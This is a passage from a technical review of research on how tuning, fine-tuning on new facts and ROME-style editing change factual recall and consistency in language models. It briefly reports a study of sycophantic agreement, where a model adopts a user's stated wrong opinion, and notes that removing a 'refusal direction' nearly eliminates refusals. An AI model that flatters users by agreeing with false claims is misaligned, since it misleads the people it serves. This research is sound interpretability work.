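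Du and colleagues also found that tuning preserves some internal representations better than others. They trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements using the base model's hidden states. On the hidden states of Llama's Instruct version, its accuracy was within 4 points of that of a classifier trained on that version directly. Tuning changed the representation of refusal more. Removing the Instruct model's own "refusal direction" from its hidden states lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95 percent.

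### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Matching maps might suggest that tuned models treat facts much as their base models do. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a large difference in behaviour when the prompt contains a false statement. They tested base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on facts such as Lionel Messi's sport. In the terse condition, the prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In the coherent condition, a passage about Messi's supposed career in the NBA came before the question. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt:

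| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to repeat a falsehood stated without evidence, but had little effect when the falsehood came with apparent evidence. Differences in prompts cannot explain these results, because base and tuned models received exactly the same tokens, with no chat template. Pandere and colleagues take the results to mean that tuned models give less weight to unsupported claims.

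Other differences between the two conditions may also contribute. The coherent passages repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question and the start of an answer. Testing a passage that repeats the false answer without evidence would help separate the effect of persuasion from that of repetition.

### The important heads mostly stay the same

Pandere and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from its memory. They used gradients to estimate how far a small change in each head's output would shift the model from one answer to the other. Context heads push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and memory heads push it towards the answer in its weights. For each model, they listed the ten most important heads of each kind and calculated the overlap between the base and tuned versions, again dividing the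 number of heads on both lists by the number on either.

The base and tuned versions shared seven to nine of the ten heads on each list, while two random lists would rarely share more than one. Overlap is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists. Averaged over the two kinds of head, it was 0.60 in Qwen, 0.74 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and only two or three per model changed from favouring one source to favouring the other.

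Because gradients only estimate a head's influence, Pandere and colleagues also intervened on the five strongest context heads and the five strongest memory heads. They amplified each group, replaced its outputs with their average, or set them to zero. In all 36 combinations of model and intervention, the rate at which the model followed the prompt moved in the predicted direction. This was partly to be expected, because they had chosen the heads by their estimated influence on the same choice of answer, and the three interventions on each group are closely related.

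A comparison with random heads is more persuasive. Replacing the outputs of five random heads from the same part of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. Doing the same to the five context heads had a much larger effect:

| Model | Fall in base model | As a share of its original rate | Fall in tuned model | As a share of its original rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 points | 46% | 10 points | 38% |
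| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41 points | 64% | 12 points | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83 points | 95% | 34 points | 92% |

The falls in percentage points are much smaller in the tuned models, but those models followed the prompt less often to begin with. The falls are fairly similar as a share of the original rates, which supports the view that models use the same heads to follow the prompt before and after tuning. The evidence for memory heads is weaker. Suppressing them raised the rate of following the prompt by 4 to 25 points, and in both Llama models the effect was no larger than the most extreme effect from ten random sets of heads.

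The connections between heads are harder to assess. Among the 50 connections with the highest estimated importance, the base and tuned versions shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen, which gives Jaccard overlaps of 0.61, 0.54 and 0.39. Pandere and colleagues had set thresholds of 0.6 for high overlap and 0.3 for low, so Gemma and Qwen fall in between. The overlap also depends on how many connections are counted. It is 0.67 in all three models for the top ten and between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top 1,000. The team measured connections only for terse statements and did not intervene on individual connections. The results allow for some rewiring, especially in Qwen.

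### Why the same heads can produce different answers

A model's answer is the token with the highest total score, so a moderate change in how much some heads contribute can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that context heads add 3 to the score of "basketball" and memory heads add 2 to the score of "football". The model answers "basketball". If tuning reduces the context heads' contribution to 1.8 and leaves the memory heads' contribution at 2, the model answers "football". The same heads are still the most important ones, so a map of their locations would look the same. If many facts have similarly close scores, the change will affect many answers.

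Pandere and colleagues call this gating, and conclude that tuning reweights a fixed set of heads. Their evidence that the heads stay the same is stronger than their evidence for the reweighting. The index they used to track each head's role is

S = (context pull − memory pull) / (|context pull| + |memory pull|)

where each pull is the head's contribution to the corresponding answer. If tuning halves both pulls, S does not change, so the index can't detect a head that has simply become weaker. Its average barely moved in any of the three models, and in Qwen it moved slightly towards context although the model's behaviour moved strongly towards memory. A direct test would restore the base model's head strengths in the tuned model and check whether it started repeating falsehoods again.

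The heads may also behave differently because their inputs have changed. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five models tested, eight heads were responsible for most of these switches. When they copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a tuned model, the tuned model switched answers about as often as before. These weights help determine what a head attends to and what it outputs, so the difference between base and tuned models does not seem to come from them.

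Gupta and colleagues also compared models from two late stages of training, one tuned on pairs of better and worse responses and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. Hints affected the later version more. They ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the hint. In two model families, this moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other version's level. Swapping six random layers, chosen after excluding those already linked to hints, moved it less than 30 percent of the way. Training had changed what earlier layers passed on, and heads in later layers responded to those changes.

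The finding concerns the last stage of training, so it may not apply to the step from base to tuned model. But it does show that a component's effect on the answer can change while its location and many of its weights stay the same. The same could happen in factual recall, since extraction depends on enrichment.

Gupta and colleagues also found that giving base and tuned models the same prompt doesn't always make the comparison fair. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, tuning significantly reduced switching in four of the six models and increased it in one.

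### Resisting a false statement differs from consistency

A false statement changes what the prompt says, while a rewording in ParaRel keeps the meaning and contains no answer to copy. The inequality from the two-part explanation shows why a model can improve on one and not the other. With a false statement in the prompt, the right answer wins if

k × (s₁ − s₂) > (r₂ − r₁) + c

where k × (s₁ − s₂) is the right answer's lead from the subject after extraction, r₂ − r₁ is the rival's advantage from the wording, and c is the extra score the rival gets from the false statement. Suppose that the lead is 1, and that a prompt for Astrid Lindgren's birthplace begins with the claim that she was born in Denmark. If the wording favours neither country and c is 3, the model answers "Denmark". If tuning reduces c to 0.5, it answers "Sweden". Now remove the false statement and use a wording that favours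 Denmark by 1.5. The model answers "Denmark" before and after tuning, because c no longer plays any part. It has become more robust to false context without becoming more consistent.

Stronger recall would help with both, but it isn't needed to explain the results of Pandere and colleagues. The terse prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, so a model could do better on them just by copying less.

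Heads that favour the remembered answer may work by suppressing copying rather than by retrieving the fact. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested such heads in the base models GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. When the prompt stated a false answer, moderately amplifying the heads' attention to it led to more correct answers. When the prompt stated the correct answer, amplifying the same heads' attention to it made the models less likely to give it. Increasing that attention tenfold left both models right less than 70 percent of the time.

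A model's resistance to false statements can depend on wording. GPT-2 gave the right answer in only 4 percent of cases when the false sentence and the sentence to complete had the same simple structure. That rose to 22 percent when Campregher and colleagues changed the false sentence to the form "Consider X. It …". They suggest that matching structures give the model a stronger cue to copy the false answer.

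Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. Attention heads before layer 17 carried the opinion to the last token position, and other heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved the answer. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions but barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. Tuning could therefore change how strongly claims in a prompt influence a model's answer while leaving retrieval, and any inconsistency under rewording, nearly unchanged.

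## What does fine-tuning on new facts do to recall?

Developers also fine-tune models to add facts, for example from recent documents. A model can learn a new fact from one sentence and still fail to recall it when the question takes another form. Learning new facts can damage its recall of old ones.

### Memorised facts that questions cannot reach

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on these biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and asked it the same questions about the other half.

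The model had memorised every biography and had seen thousands of examples of the questions, but it answered only 9.7 percent of questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. A model five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Different wording alone gave 41 percent, and five different orders of the same sentences gave 70 percent.

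To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had learned to produce the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, but a question contains only the person's name. In the model trained on five varied biographies, classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly a few words after the person's name, before any of the attributes had appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that varied text leads a model to attach the attributes to the name itself. In the three-step account of recall, this means subject enrichment can supply an attribute only if training has linked it to the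 subject.

Varying the biographies of only some people also made the model much better at answering questions about people with a single biography. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training helped too. The model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6 percent accuracy, even though each person had only one biography. In both cases, the model learned something from one set of facts that made other facts easier to retrieve.

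### Learning the questions before the documents

Large pretrained models have an advantage because their training data already contains many questions and answers. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models have the same difficulty. They trained Llama-2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, then fine-tuned it on questions about other films. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 9.5 percent of the test questions correctly before this training, 27.6 percent after training on the articles, and 30.3 percent after the fine-tuning. With the relevant article in the prompt, it answered 72.2 percent correctly.

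Jiang and colleagues also changed the order, training the model first on the questions and articles about other films and then on the articles for the test. The best version reached 48.1 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a slightly simpler version reached 62.7 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for the usual order.

In the usual order, where the model learns the articles before it is fine-tuned on questions, forgetting the articles doesn't seem to explain its wrong answers. Accuracy stayed at 30.2 percent when Jiang and colleagues repeated the test articles during that fine-tuning.

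Repetition explains part of the gain. The new method went through the questions three times, while the usual method went through them only once because further passes lowered its accuracy. With a single pass, the new method scored 33.3 percent, only 3 points more than the usual one. A fairer comparison used the same material the same number of times. The model scored 38.2 percent on the test films when each training film's questions came three times before its article, and 27.2 percent when they came after it. The order mattered less when questions and articles alternated (45.9 against 43.2 percent).

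The benefit carried over between subjects. A model trained on articles and questions about other topics answered 36.9 percent of the film questions correctly, compared with 23.6 percent for a model trained in the usual order. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model takes in new facts more usefully once it has learned how people ask for them. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that both models store the facts equally well but one is better at answering questions.

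### The same facts, learned from the same sentences

Jang and colleagues separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million parameters, on invented countries and capitals. The training had two stages:

1. Both copies learned 1,000 facts. One saw them only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other saw each fact in five request forms: the statement, a key and value ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B.").
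2. Both copies learned 1,000 new facts from identical text, in which every fact appeared only as a statement.

Any difference in how the two models retrieve the new facts must therefore come from the first stage. The table shows the share of 300 new facts for which each model generated the right capital, averaged over eight training runs:

| Prompt | Statements only in stage 1 | Five forms in stage 1 |
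|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |

With the first prompt, the models look equally good. With the list form, "- Capital of X:", one fails on every fact and the other answers nearly all of them, although neither saw that form in training. Both models gave the right capital about the same probability after the trained statement, so the failing model had learned the facts no less well. Training it four times longer on the new facts left its score on the list form at 0.000.

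The list form was not entirely new to the second model, because it differs from the key-value form of stage one only by a dash. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" have less in common with the five training forms, and the second model still failed on them most of the time. Its accuracy also fell on one of the statements. The second model had learned to answer prompts with certain endings but had not learned to handle rewording in general.

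The statement-only model's accuracy also depended on how the prompt ended. Changing the list form to "- Capital of X is" raised it from 0.000 to 0.948. Jang and colleagues tested 16 prompts and counted how many words at the end of each one matched the trained statement. Average accuracy was 0.02 with one matching word, 0.42 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.97 with four. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt made little difference.

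The facts used in stage one hardly need to resemble the new ones. After a first stage on currencies, a model's average accuracy on the list form and "The capital of X:" was 0.944, close to the 0.985 it reached after the five-form stage on capitals. A first stage with wrong capitals gave 0.681, compared with 0.012 for statements alone. The wrong-capital training used only the key-value form, so the lower score may not be due to the errors.

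Showing the model a few of the new facts as requests also improved its recall of the others. In another experiment, both stages used mostly statements, but a small share of the new facts appeared in the five request forms during stage two. When that share was 1 percent, or ten facts, accuracy on the list form rose from 0.000 to 0.122 for facts that appeared only as statements. It was 0.381 with 5 percent and 0.744 with 20 percent. When 5 percent of the facts were written as paraphrased statements instead, accuracy was only 0.003. Varied statements were enough in the biography experiment, but that model also received thousands of questions afterwards.

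### Swapping the context state

Because the final words mattered, Jang and colleagues examined the context state, the hidden state immediately before the answer. They used the statement-only model, which can complete "The capital of X is" but not "- Capital of X:". They ran the model on the statement, saved the context state in an early layer, and substituted it for the context state in a run on the list form. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse swap, which put the list form's context state into the statement, lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. Substituting a random vector of the same length did not help, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

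To test whether the new state supplied the answer itself, the researchers took it from other prompts. Accuracy was still 0.951 with a state from a prompt about a different country, 0.946 with one from a prompt about a currency, and 0.928 with one from a prompt about a population. None of these states contained the right capital, so the model must have retrieved it from its own weights. The failing prompt lacked a state at the last position that would start this retrieval.

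Much of this effect comes from the word "is". In the lowest layer, swapping the context state is the same as replacing the colon with "is", which gives an accuracy of 0.948. At layer 4 of 24, where the figures above come from, even the state from "The weather today is" restored accuracy to 0.734. By layer 6, that state gave only 0.018, while states from prompts about a country still gave 0.70 to 0.78. By then, the context state had combined the last word with information from the rest of the prompt.

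Jang and colleagues also found a single direction that does most of the work. They calculated

direction = (average context state of "The value of X is") − (average context state of "The value of X:")

The word "value" is a placeholder, so the direction contains no information about capitals. Scaling the direction to a suitable length and adding it to the context state of the list form raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921. For "The capital of X:", accuracy rose from 0.024 to 0.983. A direction calculated from a model trained on people's birth years worked almost as well for capitals (0.910).

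The direction is essentially the difference between the model's internal state on a prompt that ends in "is" and on one that ends in a colon. Adding it probably doesn't trigger fact retrieval in general. "X's capital is" already ends in "is", yet the statement-only model could answer it for only 4 percent of countries, so that prompt must lack something else.

### Shifting the context state during learning

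The swaps change retrieval after a model has learned a fact. Jang and colleagues also changed the context state during learning, then tested the model with no intervention. They repeated stage two with the statement-only model and the same sentences. As the model learned to predict the capital after "The capital of X is", they added a vector that shifted its context state towards the one typical of the list, key-value or question form. They chose the form at random for each sentence and sometimes added no vector. They calculated the vectors from the stage-one facts, so the training never included the new facts in those forms.

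The table shows accuracy afterwards on a colon-ended statement, such as "The capital of X:":

| Model and facts | No shift | Shift towards other forms | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 0.024 | 0.943 | 0.100 |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 0.246 | 0.983 | 0.445 |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 0.266 | 0.904 | 0.332 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 0.482 | 0.993 | 0.722 |

In effect, fine-tuning trained the model to produce each capital from the internal state of a colon-ended prompt, although the training prompt itself ended in "is". A real colon-ended prompt later produced a similar state. The researchers calculated the vectors from three other prompt forms, which also end in a colon like the tested form. The result therefore shows that the context state during learning affects later retrieval, but not how far the benefit would extend to prompts with other endings.

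Qwen2.5-1.5B depends much less on the single direction. After statement-only training, it answered the list form for 60 percent of the facts, and adding the direction raised this to 99 percent. The full correction is the average difference between the context states of the statement and the list form. In Pythia-410M, it restored accuracy to 0.945, but to only 0.010 after the direction was removed from it. In Qwen, the correction still restored accuracy to 0.944 without the direction. The reverse swap lowered Qwen's accuracy on the statement from 0.999 to 0.550, compared with a drop to 0.023 in Pythia-410M. Jang and colleagues suggest that Qwen has other components that support the list form, presumably from its original training.

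These experiments used only base models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which learned each invented fact from about eleven copies of one sentence. Facts from pretraining usually appear in many wordings, so retrieving them probably depends less on the last few words. Jang and colleagues expect larger models, other training data and instruction tuning to change the size of the effect. Still, the experiments show that practice with request forms can make a model more consistent without improving subject enrichment. The correlational account of the tuned LLaMA models attributes their gain in consistency to better subject enrichment.

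### A theory of access to fixed facts

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer with one attention head followed by one MLP can learn to use stored facts from few examples. They built the MLP to store a set of subject–relation–object triples and kept it fixed during fine-tuning.

Each prompt gives two solved examples and a new subject, such as "Einstein → Germany, Newton → England, Curie → ?". The prompt doesn't state the relation (nationality) or the answer (Poland). The model has to use its stored facts to infer the relation from the examples, then recall the answer. It outputs the relation, then the answer.

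Attention passes a weighted sum of the token vectors to the MLP. Let v₁ and v₂ be the weights on Einstein and Germany, and v₃ and v₄ those on Newton and England. Suppose the memory also contains a relation that links Einstein to England and Newton to Germany, such as a country each had visited. The right relation's lead over this confusing one is then proportional to

(v₁ − v₃) × (v₂ − v₄)

If all four weights are 0.25, the lead is zero because the sum doesn't show which names belong together. If the weights are 0.35 each for Einstein and Germany and 0.15 each for Newton and England, the lead is proportional to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the model chooses correctly. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a small version of the task, fine-tuning produces weights that are equal within a pair and different between pairs.

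The general proof needs several assumptions:

- Two solved examples never fit more than one relation.
- Each relation links every subject to a different answer, and the vectors of all tokens are at right angles to each other.
- At least a fixed share of prompts have a confusing relation like the one above, and at least a fixed share have a relation that links the new subject to one of the answers already shown. Without such prompts the task would be easier.
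- Fine-tuning changes only how much attention each position receives, and the training data supplies the right relation as well as the answer. Without the relation, this model could not get more than a third of the answers right.

Under these assumptions, the fine-tuned model very probably reaches at least 99 percent accuracy. The number of training prompts it needs grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of subjects. If the power were 2, going from a thousand subjects to a million would take four times as many prompts, because log n doubles. In experiments, eight prompts were often enough. Huang and colleagues found a similar attention pattern when they trained the MLP on the facts instead of constructing it.

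The theorem is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning on ten facts in new request forms noticeably improved the retrieval of hundreds of others. It does not cover rewording, because the model learns which positions to attend to, and a prompt with its parts in another order would need different weights. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the MLPs, which could damage the stored facts.

### Learning unknown facts damages known ones

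Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this risk in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model of 2023. They first sorted facts by how reliably the model could state them. They asked about each fact in ten prompts, each with different solved examples before the question:

| Category | The model's answers |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer is right in all ten prompts |
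| Maybe known | Its most probable answer is right in some of the prompts |
| Weakly known | Its most probable answer is never right, but randomly sampled answers sometimes are |
| Unknown | No answer is right |

They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. While it had learned few of them, they did almost no harm. As it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell, and a simple formula described the fall well (R² = 0.86):

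accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent at the end of training.

Fine-tuning also damaged recall of facts the model had known well. When trained only on unknown facts, the model correctly answered 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions at the best stopping point, but only 55.8 percent at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on questions about relations absent from the training set. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the harm. Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" also kept accuracy stable on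 the questions the model answered, but it declined to answer more than 40 percent of the test questions.

"Maybe known" facts are those the model recalls after some of the ten prompts but not others. A model fine-tuned on highly known facts answered 60.1 percent of the "maybe known" test questions correctly, while one fine-tuned on "maybe known" facts answered 69.9 percent correctly and did almost as well on the highly known ones. Fine-tuning on unreliably recalled facts therefore made other such facts easier to retrieve. The prompts differed in their solved examples, not in the wording of the question, so this is indirect evidence about whether recall stays consistent when a question is reworded.

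Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training set. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93 percent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such drop when the training set contained only known facts.

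They also tried training only some of the weights:

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model to answer questions in the required format but taught it almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones. This agrees with the theory of fixed memory, in which attention learns to access facts stored in the MLPs. The result is weaker evidence that attention cannot store facts, because attention has fewer weights than the MLPs and might need longer training.

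For developers who want the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a copy. They then train on all the facts with the loss

loss = (error on the training answers) + λ × (difference from the saved copy's output probabilities)

With λ = 1, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points.

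The problem also occurs in instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, one of the datasets in the LLaMA study, and tested it on facts related to those examples. Accuracy was 82.0 percent before tuning and 79.5 percent after, though it was higher partway through. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2 percent, and the model followed instructions slightly better than after ordinary tuning. The Alpaca version of LLaMA-7b lost no accuracy on ParaRel, so the loss depends on the model, the length of training or the facts tested.

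### Why new names interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered several possible causes. The model might have limited room for facts, so new ones replace old ones. It might be learning to answer whether or not it has stored the fact. Or training on a new name might interfere with recall for similar names. What the new names look like should matter only in the last case.

Researchers taught the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million name-like locations lowered its accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while learning random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand to a million.

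Intermediate names did intermediate damage. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier and measured how similar the model's hidden states for these names were to those for real cities before fine-tuning. With 10,000 facts of each type, the order was the same for similarity and damage:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
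|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, called its key, and the memory turns the key into a score for every possible answer. Training on a new fact raises the new answer's score for the new key. It also changes that answer's score for every old key, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two:

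change for the old subject = (change for the new subject) × (k_new · k_old)

for keys of length 1. Suppose, with invented scores, that "Italy" leads "Greece" by 1.2 for Milan, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" by 2 for Bergadena. If the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan is 0.71, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 1.42, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.45, the score rises by 0.90 and "Italy" still wins. As in the case of rewording, a fact with a large lead is safer.

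When a model learns many facts, their effects partly cancel because they favour different answers. In the simplified model, the size of the remaining disturbance depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. Using the similarities in the table, this product is about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like locations and about 200,000 for a million random identifiers. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they did less in the experiment. Some of the measured similarity may come from a component that all hidden states share, which would make the relevant overlap seem larger than it is. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and its safest use is to compare types of name when the number of new facts is the same.

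They also tracked the hidden state at the end of each held-out name in a middle layer. Learning the question format changed this state by about 5 percent. The change stayed at that level when the new facts used random identifiers but grew to about 11 percent when they used name-like locations. With self-distillation, it stayed near 5 percent even for name-like locations. New facts can therefore disturb the representations of old subjects, the part of recall that remained intact in the failures Jang and colleagues studied.

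### A lost fact or a lost way of retrieving it

A wrong answer after fine-tuning can mean that the weights no longer contain the fact, or that the model can no longer retrieve it from that question. The statement-only model's failures on the list form were retrieval failures, because the same model gave the right capital after another prompt.

The damage to old facts is harder to classify. The models answered the held-out questions correctly in the same format earlier in training, so an unfamiliar format is not the cause. But the accuracy scores show only that the answers became wrong, not whether the models lost the facts. In the simplified memory, learning about Bergadena adds a competing score for Greece but leaves the link between Milan and Italy as strong as before. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may come from worse recall of facts that the model still holds.

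The methods of Jang and colleagues could help settle this. Suppose a fine-tuned model now places Milan in Greece. Researchers could ask about Milan in other request forms, or replace the context state with one from a question about Lyon that the model still answers correctly. If the model then names Italy, it still has the fact, because a state from a question about Lyon does not contain the answer for Milan. Copying the state at "Milan" from the model before fine-tuning would be less informative, since that state may already contain the answer.

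Failure in all these tests would make a real loss more likely without proving it, because some untried prompt or state might still work.

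## Does editing the recall pathway change consistency?

Ordinary fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights at once, so it is hard to tell which change altered an answer. Model editing, usually done to replace one fact with another, changes only a small, chosen part of the model, so it can test whether that part causally affects recall. If several wordings of a question depend on the same component, changing that component should change the answer to all of them. If the answer changes for only one wording, the model probably relies on different components for the others.

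Suppose researchers edit an early MLP layer so that a model gives Norway as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. The edit changes the hidden state at her name in the same way for "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and "Astrid Lindgren is originally from". It therefore also tests whether a strong enough signal at her name can make the two answers agree.

### How a ROME edit works

After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W, the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, as a memory that maps a key k to a value Wk. Here, a key is the full list of coefficients the layer computes for a subject, whereas Geva and colleagues used "key" to mean a single row of the first matrix.

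One of their edits made GPT-2 XL treat Pierre Curie, a physicist, as someone who worked in medicine. The method has three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie" and average the coefficients at the last token of the name. The result is k*.
2. Find the value. Leave the weights alone and adjust the MLP's output vector at that token until the model completes "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". A penalty discourages vectors that also change how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a". The result is v*.
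3. Change the weights so that k* produces v*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The added part is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which gives a matrix of rank one. For any other subject with key k, the layer's output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

For Pierre Curie's key, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes v*. If the fraction is 0.1 for the physicist Robert Millikan, the output for his key moves a tenth as much. The edit is specific to a subject as long as other subjects have different enough keys. It does not depend on how the relation is worded, because the key comes from the name.

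### Success on paraphrases and similar subjects

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that they built partly from ParaRel. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. For similar subjects that should keep the old object, success means that the old object is still more probable. The figures are percentages:

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
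|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

Like ROME, both kinds of fine-tuning changed a single layer. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much each weight can change, usually changed the answer to the edited prompt but succeeded on only about half the paraphrases. Fine-tuning without the limit did well on paraphrases but often produced the new object for similar subjects too. ROME largely avoided both problems.

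ROME worked best at the last subject position in the middle layers, and its effect carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18. Editing attention in late layers made GPT-2 XL repeat the new object but did not more widely change what it wrote about the subject. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) suggests this is because an attention head delivers a weighted average over several positions, which dilutes a new value before it reaches the last position. In that study, editing attention installed new behaviour only if the edit also changed where the head attends.

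The paraphrase scores overstate how consistent an edited model is. A paraphrase counts as a success if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if the probabilities are 3 and 2 percent and the model answers with something else. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's average lead over the old one was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. ROME also works in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", where the subject is Seattle.

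These scores don't cover other questions about the same subject. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Pierre Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. These statements fit his new profession, but the model might also write them if his hidden state now promoted medical words whatever the question. Paraphrases would then get the same answer for the wrong reason, because the answer would no longer depend on which relation the question asked about. Asking the edited model where Curie was born would help to rule this out.

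### Edits in free generation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits under more realistic conditions. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct answer one token at a time, checked whether it predicted each next token, and stopped at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues instead added an instruction to the question, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the answer.

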